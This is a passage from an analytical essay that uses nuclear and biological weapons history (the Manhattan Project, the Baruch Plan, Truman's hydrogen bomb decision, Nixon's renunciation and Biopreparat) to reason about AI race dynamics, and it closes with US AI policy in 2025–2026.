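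Hitler, by contrast, did hear of a similar danger. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction might continue indefinitely, and getting no final answer. Hitler disliked the idea that the Earth might become a glowing star under his rule. But this is weak evidence that fear of a global catastrophe stopped anyone, because Speer wrote his account decades later and Inside Science attributes Germany's decision not to pursue a bomb in earnest mostly to logistics.

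Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with checking whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere but criticizes how they did it. Secrecy prevented outside review, and those doing the calculations wanted the bomb to work. He suggests that a separate team could have repeated the analysis and another could have been told to argue against going ahead. As a warning, he cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. They had spent longer on that calculation than the wartime physicists had on theirs, and they knew more about fusion. The comparison is imperfect because predicting a yield requires an accurate figure, while ruling out ignition requires only a safe bound. Still, the chance that the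 physicists had made a mistake was surely much higher than three in a million.

The check barely delayed the Manhattan Project, which put speed first in other respects. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* describes how the project's managers funded several methods at once so that the failure of one would not delay them. When copper ran short, they borrowed about 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury. They believed they were racing Germany, which had chosen in 1942 not to mount a comparable effort. When Germany's defeat was imminent, few people at Los Alamos asked whether they should continue. The CERN Courier names the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left, as a notable exception.

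The scientists thought a German bomb would be a disaster, but they took the still greater danger of ignition seriously and went on after convincing themselves that it was negligible. The ignition scare therefore doesn't show leaders knowingly risking the world. The scientists relied on their own assessment, and the episode doesn't show what a president would have done if they had calculated a 1 percent chance of ignition.

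### The American monopoly

For four years after Hiroshima, only the United States had nuclear weapons. This is the closest that any state has come to a decisive strategic advantage. These are the American totals from Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, alongside Soviet totals from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*:

| Year | American weapons | Soviet weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 0 |
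| 1946 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 369 | 5 |

Other counts are lower. *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country* gives a US total of 2 weapons in 1945 and 299 in 1950, and some official figures give 13 for 1947.

The United States could have done less at short notice than even these numbers suggest. Truman was shocked when David Lilienthal, chairman of the new Atomic Energy Commission, told him in April 1947 how few bombs there were and that none was assembled. A trained crew needed about two days to put one together. As late as 1948, the Air Force had only about thirty bombers that could carry atomic bombs.

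This scarcity was partly a choice. After the war many scientists left Los Alamos, and the government shut down one of its three plutonium reactors to preserve it. A government determined to turn its monopoly into supremacy would have built bombs as fast as it could. But American officials also thought they had plenty of time. Groves expected the Soviet Union to need up to twenty years to build a bomb, and in July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought 1953 was the most likely date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following month, on 29 August.

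#### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up its monopoly, on conditions. Before Hiroshima, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had already proposed making the Soviet Union a partner in the project to prevent an arms race. Ord reports that Roosevelt was interested but Churchill blocked the idea. Ord thinks little would have been lost by it, since Soviet spies already had the main secrets.

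In March 1946 a group under Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, then the State Department's second-ranking official, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. A country would have broken the rules just by having its own uranium mine or bomb-material plant, so the authority wouldn't have had to rely only on catching cheats.

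Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would hand over its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban the bomb and destroy all existing weapons within three months, and only later discuss controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's atomic commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

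Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have ended the American monopoly without any way to verify that Soviet laboratories had stopped weapons work. Truman told Baruch that the country shouldn't throw away its gun until it was sure that others couldn't arm. Baruch spoke of "winning weapons", so at least some American officials thought the bomb offered a very large advantage.

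Better terms probably wouldn't have saved the plan in 1946. Stalin had ordered a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and the first Soviet reactor started up five days before the December vote. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), which draws on Soviet sources, concludes that Stalin wanted a bomb of his own and wouldn't have settled for international control. A country that is behind has good reason to refuse a freeze, even if it would prefer that nobody had the weapon.

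#### Preventive war

Another way to keep the monopoly was to stop the Soviet Union by force. In a January 1946 memorandum, Groves wrote that if Americans were truly realistic, they would not let any country not firmly allied with them make nuclear weapons, and would destroy its capacity to make them before it got far enough to threaten them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten war to force Moscow to accept international control. Calls for a preventive attack grew louder after the Soviet Union tested its bomb. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, publicly proposed a war to compel peace. Days later Major General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, told a reporter he could break up the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

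Truman's administration disowned Matthews, and the Air Force suspended Anderson. In a broadcast on 1 September, Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators. But the historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in his 1988 article *A "Wasting Asset"* that other officials also discussed such ideas quite widely in the years after the first Soviet test, because they could see the American advantage shrinking.

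The moral objection appears to have been sincere. In July 1948 Truman told a meeting of officials that the bomb killed women, children and unarmed people, and that the country had to treat it differently from ordinary weapons. He also kept it under civilian control when the military asked for custody. NSC-68, the strategy paper officials prepared for him in April 1950, said many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

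But NSC-68 also said that an attack probably wouldn't succeed. It predicted that the bombs alone wouldn't make the Kremlin surrender and that the Soviet army could still take most of Europe and Asia. A committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon had reached a similar conclusion in May 1949. It estimated that nuclear attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but wouldn't bring surrender or seriously hinder an invasion of Western Europe. It also expected many people in the Soviet Union to rally behind their government. The United States had reduced its armed forces from about 12 million to 1.5 million people, so it had no army that could occupy the Soviet Union afterwards.

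The monopoly wasn't much use for threats either. After Stalin blockaded the western half of Berlin in June 1948, the United States sent bombers to Britain. They were the same type that had attacked Hiroshima, although these planes couldn't carry nuclear bombs. Stalin may have been more cautious as a result, since he didn't shoot down the planes that supplied the city, but he kept up the blockade for almost a year.

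All this suggests that the American nuclear monopoly was never decisive, at least against a country as large and as used to heavy losses as the Soviet Union. In 1946 the United States had too few bombs. By 1949 it had enough to do terrible damage, but its planners expected a long war, in which they might lose Western Europe, rather than a Soviet surrender. To gain a decisive advantage, the United States would have had to produce bombs much faster and keep a large army, both of which it could probably have done, and also be willing to kill millions of people.

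Truman's restraint is therefore only modest evidence against the expectation that states will seize dominance whatever the risk. His advisers thought the option he refused would bring heavy losses and probably fail, so he never had to decide whether to refuse an easy victory.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 made American officials look for a way to regain their lead. The obvious candidate was the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", in which a fission bomb ignites deuterium. Physicists had studied it since 1942 without finding a design that worked. In October the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build it. Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met in Washington and delivered their report on 30 October.

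None of the eight would endorse giving the Super high priority, but they supported other work on nuclear weapons. They wanted more uranium and plutonium, atomic weapons for the battlefield, and tests of a "booster" that used a little fusion to strengthen a fission bomb.

Some of the committee's reasons were technical. The Super would probably need tritium, a form of hydrogen made in reactors, and making it would use neutrons that could otherwise produce plutonium. Only exploding a bomb could establish whether its design worked. Even so, the committee thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. A large Super could devastate hundreds of square miles, but it was unclear whether it would destroy more per dollar than fission bombs, and small ones would certainly not be economical. Once the ignition problem was solved, only the means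 of delivery would limit the bomb's size, since deuterium is cheap. The committee thought such a bomb could only be used to kill civilians in vast numbers.

The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce it. Conant, Oppenheimer and four others signed an annex that said the Super should never be produced, because the "extreme dangers to mankind" outweighed any military advantage. They worried about what radioactivity from a few very large bombs might do to the whole world. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947) had already made estimates for ordinary atomic bombs. In answer to fears of a Soviet Super, the six argued that an American one wouldn't deter the Soviet Union from building its own, and that if Moscow ever used it, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return.

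Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote the other annex. They called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light", stronger language than the majority used, but made a more conditional proposal, in which the United States would invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build such weapons. They argued that the pledge wouldn't need inspectors at first, because a country couldn't be confident in its bomb without testing it, and others could detect the test. If a country broke the pledge, the existing American bombs would be enough to retaliate.

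The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden, so only the members who attended were unanimous. He had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort but couldn't conclude that the country should refrain from one. Oppenheimer had trouble explaining the majority's position when the government reviewed his security clearance in 1954. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said that the opposition could not be unqualified and permanent, then conceded under questioning that the annex had opposed the programme itself, not just a crash effort.

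#### The case for building it

Teller had argued since the war that nobody could prevent the hydrogen bomb if it was possible. He wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that they could delay it by a few years at most. After the Soviet test he campaigned for a large programme. Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, went to Washington to lobby for it and offered to help build the reactors that would make the tritium.

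Lewis Strauss, a former banker, was the main supporter of the Super on the Atomic Energy Commission. He wrote to Truman in November that the United States should be as completely armed as any possible enemy, so it shouldn't give up a weapon that an enemy could be expected to get. He doubted that a government of atheists would refrain from building it on moral grounds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, said that it would be "intolerable" if only the Soviet Union had it. In January they called renunciation "foolhardy altruism". They thought the Super would deter war and be useful if war came, and they feared that renouncing it might look like a first step towards renouncing all nuclear weapons.

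Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, went furthest, telling Truman that catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union got the Super first, while an American lead offered a chance of survival. He plainly thought being first could be decisive. Strauss and the Joint Chiefs mostly argued that being second would be unacceptable, which one could believe without hoping to dominate the Soviet Union.

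#### Truman's decision

Three of the Commission's five members opposed an immediate programme. The Commission told Truman that it could not finally resolve the question itself, and attached the scientists' advice to its report, which appears in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. On 18 November Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Acheson, who was now Secretary of State, to study the matter. Johnson wanted the bomb and Lilienthal didn't, so Acheson's opinion mattered most. He listened to Oppenheimer but couldn't see how an example of restraint would persuade a hostile and suspicious government to disarm.

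Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of McMahon's committee, had already revealed the secret on 1 November by mentioning a new superbomb on television. Newspapers soon took up the story, and Truman now faced pressure from the public as well as from Congress and the military.

The three officials recommended that the Commission find out whether the weapon was feasible, while the government reviewed its strategy as a whole. Lilienthal signed but objected that the review should come first, because the country had come to rely on nuclear weapons without really deciding to. They took the recommendation to Truman on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. According to R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who worked with the three, Truman asked whether the Russians could build such a bomb. When they said yes, he replied that there was no choice. He announced the same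 day that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In March he made the programme more urgent and told the Commission to prepare for production.

Truman's question did not address the central argument of the scientists' report, which admitted that the Soviet Union might succeed but explained why the United States would still be able to retaliate. Perhaps his advisers had persuaded him that this was wrong, but the accounts of the meeting record no discussion of it. The debate had taken three months, and research continued throughout, so it hardly slowed the government down.

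Truman's decision went against the committee's advice, but not against a scientific consensus. Teller and Lawrence, who supported the bomb, were distinguished physicists too, and the committee's report was as much about ethics and strategy as about physics. There is little sign that Truman thought building the bomb would gravely endanger the United States. He seems to have thought the danger was in not having it. In the terms of the race models, he rated defeat as very bad and the added risk as small, so his decision doesn't show how much shared danger he would have knowingly accepted.

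The technical doubts at first proved justified. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (August 1950) still left open whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked practical, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses separate fusion fuel before igniting it. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* notes that Oppenheimer, a leading opponent of the weapon, then stopped opposing it, largely because he thought the Soviet Union would inevitably build a hydrogen bomb. Strauss had used much the same reasoning.

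### Would restraint have been matched?

The tests that followed were crucial to later arguments about whether Truman missed a chance:

| Date | Test | Explosive force, in TNT equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | American "Mike", the first full-scale hydrogen device, far too heavy to drop from a plane | 10.4 megatons |
| 16 November 1952 | American "King", a pure fission bomb | 500 kilotons |
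| 12 August 1953 | Soviet "layer cake", with fusion fuel wrapped around a fission bomb | 400 kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | American Castle Bravo | 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | First Soviet bomb with separate fission and fusion stages | 1.6 megatons |

Historians date the first Soviet hydrogen bomb differently because they disagree about whether the layer cake counts. Vaynman and Williams (2005) say both countries had thermonuclear weapons by 1953, while Milestone Documents dates the first Soviet one to 1955. The layer cake did use fusion, but most of its energy came from fission, and its design couldn't be scaled up to the almost unlimited size that had alarmed the American scientists.

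Soviet evidence gives little reason to think that Stalin would have copied American restraint. Soviet physicists proposed work on a fusion bomb in 1946. Andrei Sakharov thought of the "layer cake" bomb design in 1948, a year before the American debate. In June 1948 the Soviet government formally ordered research on a hydrogen bomb, partly because of information from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and his police chief, Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the project. He believed they would have taken an American renunciation for a trick or weakness and tried to exploit it. Sakharov was well placed to judge the mood of the programme, although he didn't take part in Stalin's decisions.

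The American decision may nonetheless have sped up the Soviet programme. The Soviet government ordered the development of an actual bomb on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. The timing suggests a reaction but doesn't prove one, since Soviet scientists already had a promising design. Either way, the decree concerned the pace of a project already under way.

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, made a better argument for restraint in *The Advisors* (1976). He thought the United States could have waited safely even if the Soviet Union didn't. By the time the Soviet Union tested its layer cake in 1953, the Americans had already tested a slightly more powerful fission bomb. York estimated that if they had begun serious work on the Super only then, they would have had one at about the same time as the Soviet Union or shortly afterwards.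 Meanwhile, their large stock of fission bombs would have protected them. The committee had told the Commission essentially the same thing in 1949.

York's case is persuasive about what would have happened, but he wrote it knowing when the later tests took place. In January 1950 Truman's advisers knew only that the Soviet Union had just tested an atomic bomb, years earlier than most of them had expected. Fuchs confessed to spying that month, and the advisers could reasonably fear another surprise. But they treated the likelihood that Stalin would go ahead as if it settled the question, and didn't ask how bad a Soviet lead of a year or two would be, given the bombs the United States already had.

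The proposal by Fermi and Rabi might have slowed the competition without requiring much trust. If the United States and the Soviet Union had pledged not to test, neither could have been confident that it had a working superbomb, and each would have been able to see a violation by the other. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had led American science during the war, and a panel under Oppenheimer urged the government to postpone the Mike test and explore such an agreement. The government went ahead with the test and never offered the agreement, though Stalin might well have refused it.

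### How far the analogy goes

Accidents aside, a nuclear bomb does nothing until someone uses it, so it can't escape its makers' control in the way that an AI system might. Truman could build the hydrogen bomb and still decide never to drop it, but a government that built a superintelligence and lost control of it could not make that later choice.

Early nuclear weapons endangered Americans far less than their enemies. In 1950 the Soviet Union had about five bombs and no good way to deliver them to American cities. The possibility that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere is a closer parallel to losing control of AI, because it would have killed the builders along with everyone else. The scientists responsible took it very seriously, but they could settle the question by calculation because they understood the physics well enough to set an upper limit on the danger. There is no comparable calculation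 for whether an advanced AI system will obey its developers.

Fermi and Rabi could rely on other countries noticing a hydrogen bomb test, which any country would need to carry out before it could trust the weapon. Developers can train and test an AI system inside a data centre without anyone outside seeing the result, so an agreement on AI would need inspections of the kind that Stalin refused in 1946.

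Ord adds that governments built the atomic bomb as a weapon during a world war, whereas private companies are developing AI for many purposes in peacetime. In 2022 he hoped that this difference would prevent the same kind of arms race. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI.

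## Biological weapons: American renunciation and Soviet expansion

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. About two years later the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme, and a few months after that it signed a treaty banning such weapons. Both countries already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither needed biological weapons to deter the other. In each country a well-connected biologist argued for the course the government took.

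### The review of 1969

The American review began in the spring of 1969, when Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for a study of chemical and biological weapons, according to summaries of official papers in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Nixon ordered one on the recommendation of Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser. By then the United States had stocks of agents to kill people, make them ill and destroy crops.

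In October the staff of the National Security Council summarised the agencies' views, describing biological agents as cheap and highly toxic, but unreliable and hard to confine to a target. Retaliation with germs would come too late to be useful, because it takes time to detect an attack, strike back and infect the enemy. In an all-out nuclear war the germs would probably be redundant. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility", but thought agents that only made people ill might help in a first strike against a poor country that could not retaliate.

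Laird's office recommended keeping only defensive research, and every agency agreed except the Joint Chiefs of Staff. When the full Council met on 18 November, it spent most of its time on chemical weapons, which suggests the biological question was nearly settled.

The armed services may not have wanted the weapons much. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, recalled that Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory, had great trouble persuading any of them to buy one. A commander needs to know how many aircraft to send, and that depends on the dose that infects a person. The Army knew this dose for tularemia, a bacterial disease, because hundreds of Seventh-day Adventist conscientious objectors had let its doctors infect them and then took antibiotics. Meselson believed the Air Force still didn't buy the weapon. He said this at 94, in an interview for Statecraft's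 *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, and he probably exaggerated, since the United States did hold stocks.

But Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that secret field trials had shown the weapons could kill on a massive scale. American planners feared that poorer countries would adopt them as a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb, and Nixon's renunciation may have been meant to mislead those countries into thinking germs weren't worth the effort. If so, American officials thought the weapons added little to their own nuclear arsenal but could be very useful to a country without one. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him making the first half of this argument in private, saying that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

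### What the scientists changed

Meselson had come across the subject in 1963, during a summer job at the government's arms control agency. On a visit to Fort Detrick he asked a colonel why it made anthrax spores, and the colonel replied that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best reason to stop. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries couldn't, so it had nothing to gain from showing the world a cheap way to kill millions of people.

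He had little success at first. In 1967 he helped write a letter, signed by some 5,000 scientists, that asked President Johnson to review American policy and not to use chemical or biological weapons in Vietnam (Harvard Magazine, *A celebration of Matthew Meselson*, 2018). No full review followed under Johnson. Nixon said in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that there had been none for over 15 years.

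Meselson gained a contact in the administration when Nixon appointed Kissinger, whom Meselson knew as a friend from Harvard. Kissinger ran into Meselson at Boston airport and asked what to do about Meselson's "thing", and Meselson offered to write some papers. He also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a lethal organism from space. Kissinger later told him that he had passed the novel to Nixon and that it had made a big impression.

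Other scientists supported this policy. In July 1969 Meselson co-chaired a private meeting of 29 people, including several leading biologists and Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff, who later helped prepare Kissinger for the review. Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, reported to Kissinger that the group thought biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. Minutes at the Nixon Library (2019) show that the White House science office was represented at the main interagency meeting in October. According to the historians Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan (2009), the President's Science Advisory Committee had also recommended ending the offensive programme.

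Ashton Carter, a later Secretary of Defense, said that Meselson was more responsible than anyone else for the treaty that followed. But in a letter to the historian Niall Ferguson, Meselson (2010) placed himself "on the periphery" and gave Kissinger much of the credit, because he had made every agency argue both for and against each option. On the day of the announcement, Meselson asked Kissinger whether his paper had been useful. Kissinger said it had, because it showed people inside and outside the government working together.

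Nixon's other decisions from the same period help to separate the influence of scientific advice from that of low military value:

| Weapon | Military interest | Scientists' advice | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological agents | Doubtful, though the Joint Chiefs objected to giving them up | Give them up | Gave them up |
| Toxins (poisons made by living things) | No immediate use, but the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option | Meselson urged giving them up | Gave them up in February 1970 |
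| Lethal chemical weapons | Useful for retaliation in Europe | The July meeting thought a limited deterrent might be reasonable | Kept them, but promised not to use them first |
| Tear gas in Vietnam | In regular use | The July meeting was troubled by it | Kept using it |

Tear gas was the only one of these weapons that American forces were using in battle, and the scientists made no progress against it. Kissinger told Meselson that he didn't expect a major decision on it until the war was over. The advisers succeeded when they opposed weapons that few commanders would miss. Their work may have led Nixon to act sooner or more thoroughly, but it probably would not have persuaded him to give up a weapon that his generals considered essential.

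Meselson's influence is clearest on toxins. Laird was willing to give up those that came from living organisms but wanted to keep any that chemists could synthesise. Meselson argued for giving up all of them, and Nixon did. Kissinger later told Meselson that a passage with no science in it had persuaded Nixon. It quoted a newspaper editorial whose writer asked how the President could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. Meselson's accounts of Kissinger's own position are not quite consistent. In 2010 he wrote that Kissinger had recommended renouncing toxins in the end, but in the later interview he said that Kissinger had favoured Laird's compromise in his paper for Nixon.

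Nobody in the review seems to have thought that biological weapons could bring a decisive strategic advantage, so Nixon gave up far less than if he had renounced a weapon he expected to win wars. He also didn't wait for the Soviet Union to renounce them, whereas Truman had gone ahead with the hydrogen bomb once he heard that the Soviets could build one.

### Ovchinnikov and Biopreparat

Soviet scientists had worked on anthrax since at least the 1930s. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* describes a military institute's progress on a human vaccine in 1935. But Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology fell far behind. In the early 1970s, Western researchers were learning to move genes between organisms. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who became a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, saw this as both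 a danger and an opportunity.

The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov argued that molecular biology could produce new kinds of weapons and that the Soviet Union had to catch up. He reportedly persuaded the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that such weapons were necessary. According to the encyclopaedia article *Yuri Ovchinnikov (biochemist)*, he sat on the secret council at the centre of the programme and obtained large sums for his research by stressing its military uses. In 1984 the government reportedly gave him $300 million for a new institute of thirteen connected buildings. Historians can't tell how far he believed his own warnings. Much of what they know comes from people who worked in the programme, and military archives remain closed. Still, he had a strong reason to make the weapons sound promising, because the armed forces could fund biology on a scale that civilian ministries couldn't.

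Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet biological weapons programme, testified to the U.S. House of Representatives that the Soviet Union decided to expand the programme at the end of 1971 (*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). It signed the Biological Weapons Convention months later, in April 1972, so its leadership was planning to break the treaty before joining it.

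The Soviet government soon created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* dates it to 1973, though the order that established it seems to be from April 1974. It grew to about forty research and production sites, a dozen of them major complexes. A list from CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, includes an institute for bacteria at Obolensk and one for viruses at Koltsovo, as well as the Ministry of Defence's own laboratories. Ken Alibek, a senior manager who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that Biopreparat employed over 30,000 people and the whole programme about 60,000.

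Its researchers tried things that no other country's programme had attempted. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes Hunter, a project to combine bacteria and viruses so that an antibiotic given to kill the bacteria would release the virus. Researchers also worked on substances that control the body's functions, in what *Nuclear blindness* calls the Ovchinnikov bioregulator programme.

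Most of the scientists had no influence on policy, and some didn't know at first what they were joining. In 1974 the defence ministry offered Vladimir Pasechnik his own laboratory, with an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists he could recruit. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), he expected to do basic research and understood the laboratory's real purpose only once it was running.

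The argument that biological weapons had little military value applied to the Soviet Union too, because it also had nuclear weapons and its germs would have been just as slow and hard to control. Yet it expanded its program, so a government won't necessarily recognize how useful a weapon is, even if it looks into the question. Laird's officials could discuss giving up the weapons with scientists who had no stake in them, while Ovchinnikov gained money and standing from the weapons he recommended.

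### The accident at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of more than a million people. Alibek later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody had replaced it before production resumed. At least 66 people died. A scientist who had worked there told Alibek that 105 had died, but nobody has confirmed that figure.

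Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the security service, confiscated hospital records. Two local pathologists secretly kept tissue samples and notes that showed the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson had understood the American programme well, but in the 1980s he misjudged the Soviet one and found the meat story plausible. After President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, Meselson led a team to the city. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died farther along the same line.

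The accident showed Soviet leaders that their weapons could kill their own citizens, but they continued the programme. They built a larger anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in a thinly populated part of Kazakhstan. Zilinskas, a specialist on the programme, still lists the Sverdlovsk institute among the major offensive sites of the 1980s. Soviet leaders were plainly willing to endanger a city and lie about it. That is a smaller risk than endangering the whole country, and there is no good evidence that they expected either a national catastrophe or a decisive advantage.

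### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Leitenberg says that American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site inspection from an earlier British draft, while Tucker and Mahan say that the draft never included it. The United States could accept the risk of signing a treaty it couldn't check because it had already given up the weapons and still had its nuclear deterrent if Moscow cheated.

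Soviet officials also suspected cheating. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues didn't believe Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans had hidden their programme better. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in 2000 that American intelligence may have encouraged the suspicion, because the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of secret weapons work. If the suspicion was sincere, Soviet visits to American laboratories might have reduced it. But it may have been an excuse for officials who wanted the weapons anyway, in which case only inspections of Soviet sites could have helped.

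The United States did not want biological weapons, and it did not restart its offensive programme when it came to suspect, after Sverdlovsk, that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty. The treaty failed to stop the Soviet Union, which did want the weapons. A government that thought frontier AI might be decisive would find it much harder to tolerate a rival's suspected cheating.

Meselson thought that a treaty could help even without inspections. A former Soviet negotiator had told him that when officials discuss a secret programme, somebody from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if the other side finds out. If any Soviet official raised that worry in 1971, it didn't prevail, and for years it would have been easy to dismiss. Western governments learned the full extent of the programme only from insiders, beginning with Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989. In 1993, after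 Yeltsin's admission, the United States and Britain were still challenging Russia about the programme, and Western experts could not visit some of the Ministry of Defence's laboratories.

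## The White House and frontier AI, 2025–2026

Historians can read Truman's private papers but not yet those of Donald Trump's second presidency, so for now they have to rely on his administration's orders, his public remarks and the delays he has been willing to accept. Trump has said that whoever wins in AI wins, and that he has no concerns about human extinction. But his administration has also permitted sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China, and one of its orders led an American company to withdraw its best models for almost three weeks.

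### Dominance in the official texts

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024, shortly before Trump returned to office. It wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI and data-centre companies and to give their supplies the highest defence priority. Congress has not created the programme.

The closest thing to a federal project to build AGI is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order, which appears in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. Its tasks are more modest. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*, the Department of Energy had to identify federal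 computing power, such as the supercomputers at its national laboratories, and catalogue scientific datasets within 120 days. The administration hoped for faster progress on materials, semiconductors, quantum technology and energy. That could add to American power over time through research and growth, but the mission applies AI to science and does not direct anyone to build AGI.

The administration's main statement of strategy is the AI Action Plan of July 2025. It opens with a quotation from Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (White House's *Winning the Race* (2025)). Taken literally, this comes close to a decisive strategic advantage, but the plan itself describes a more modest aim. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), argues that the country with the largest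 AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Its main proposals are to remove regulations, build data centres and export American AI to allies. It also recommends research into understanding and controlling AI systems, and tests of frontier models for national security risks, but neither measure would require anyone to slow down.

People can easily build a more aggressive argument on the same documents. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate among Harvard students in which one team argued that a decisive advantage could be too important for the United States to wait for proper legislation. The other team replied that speed does not by itself make a country secure. The organisers assigned the students to their sides, so the debate is evidence that people who study defence are discussing the argument, but not that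 officials hold it.

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" as far as the law allows, which has made the administration's aims harder to interpret. When officials now promise that America will lead the world in super intelligence, they mean AI in general. They have not announced a plan to build superintelligence in the usual, stricter sense.

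### An optional month of testing

Trump began his second term by revoking President Biden's order on AI oversight, and he did not issue a fuller one of his own for more than sixteen months. A draft ready in May 2026 would have let companies give security agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support.

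The White House invited the heads of several AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours before the start. Trump explained that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of the United States' lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, attribute the reversal to a call that morning from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into compulsory licensing. They also report a simpler explanation from an unnamed source, that Trump "just hates regulation". If that is right, his remark about China may have been an after-the-fact justification.

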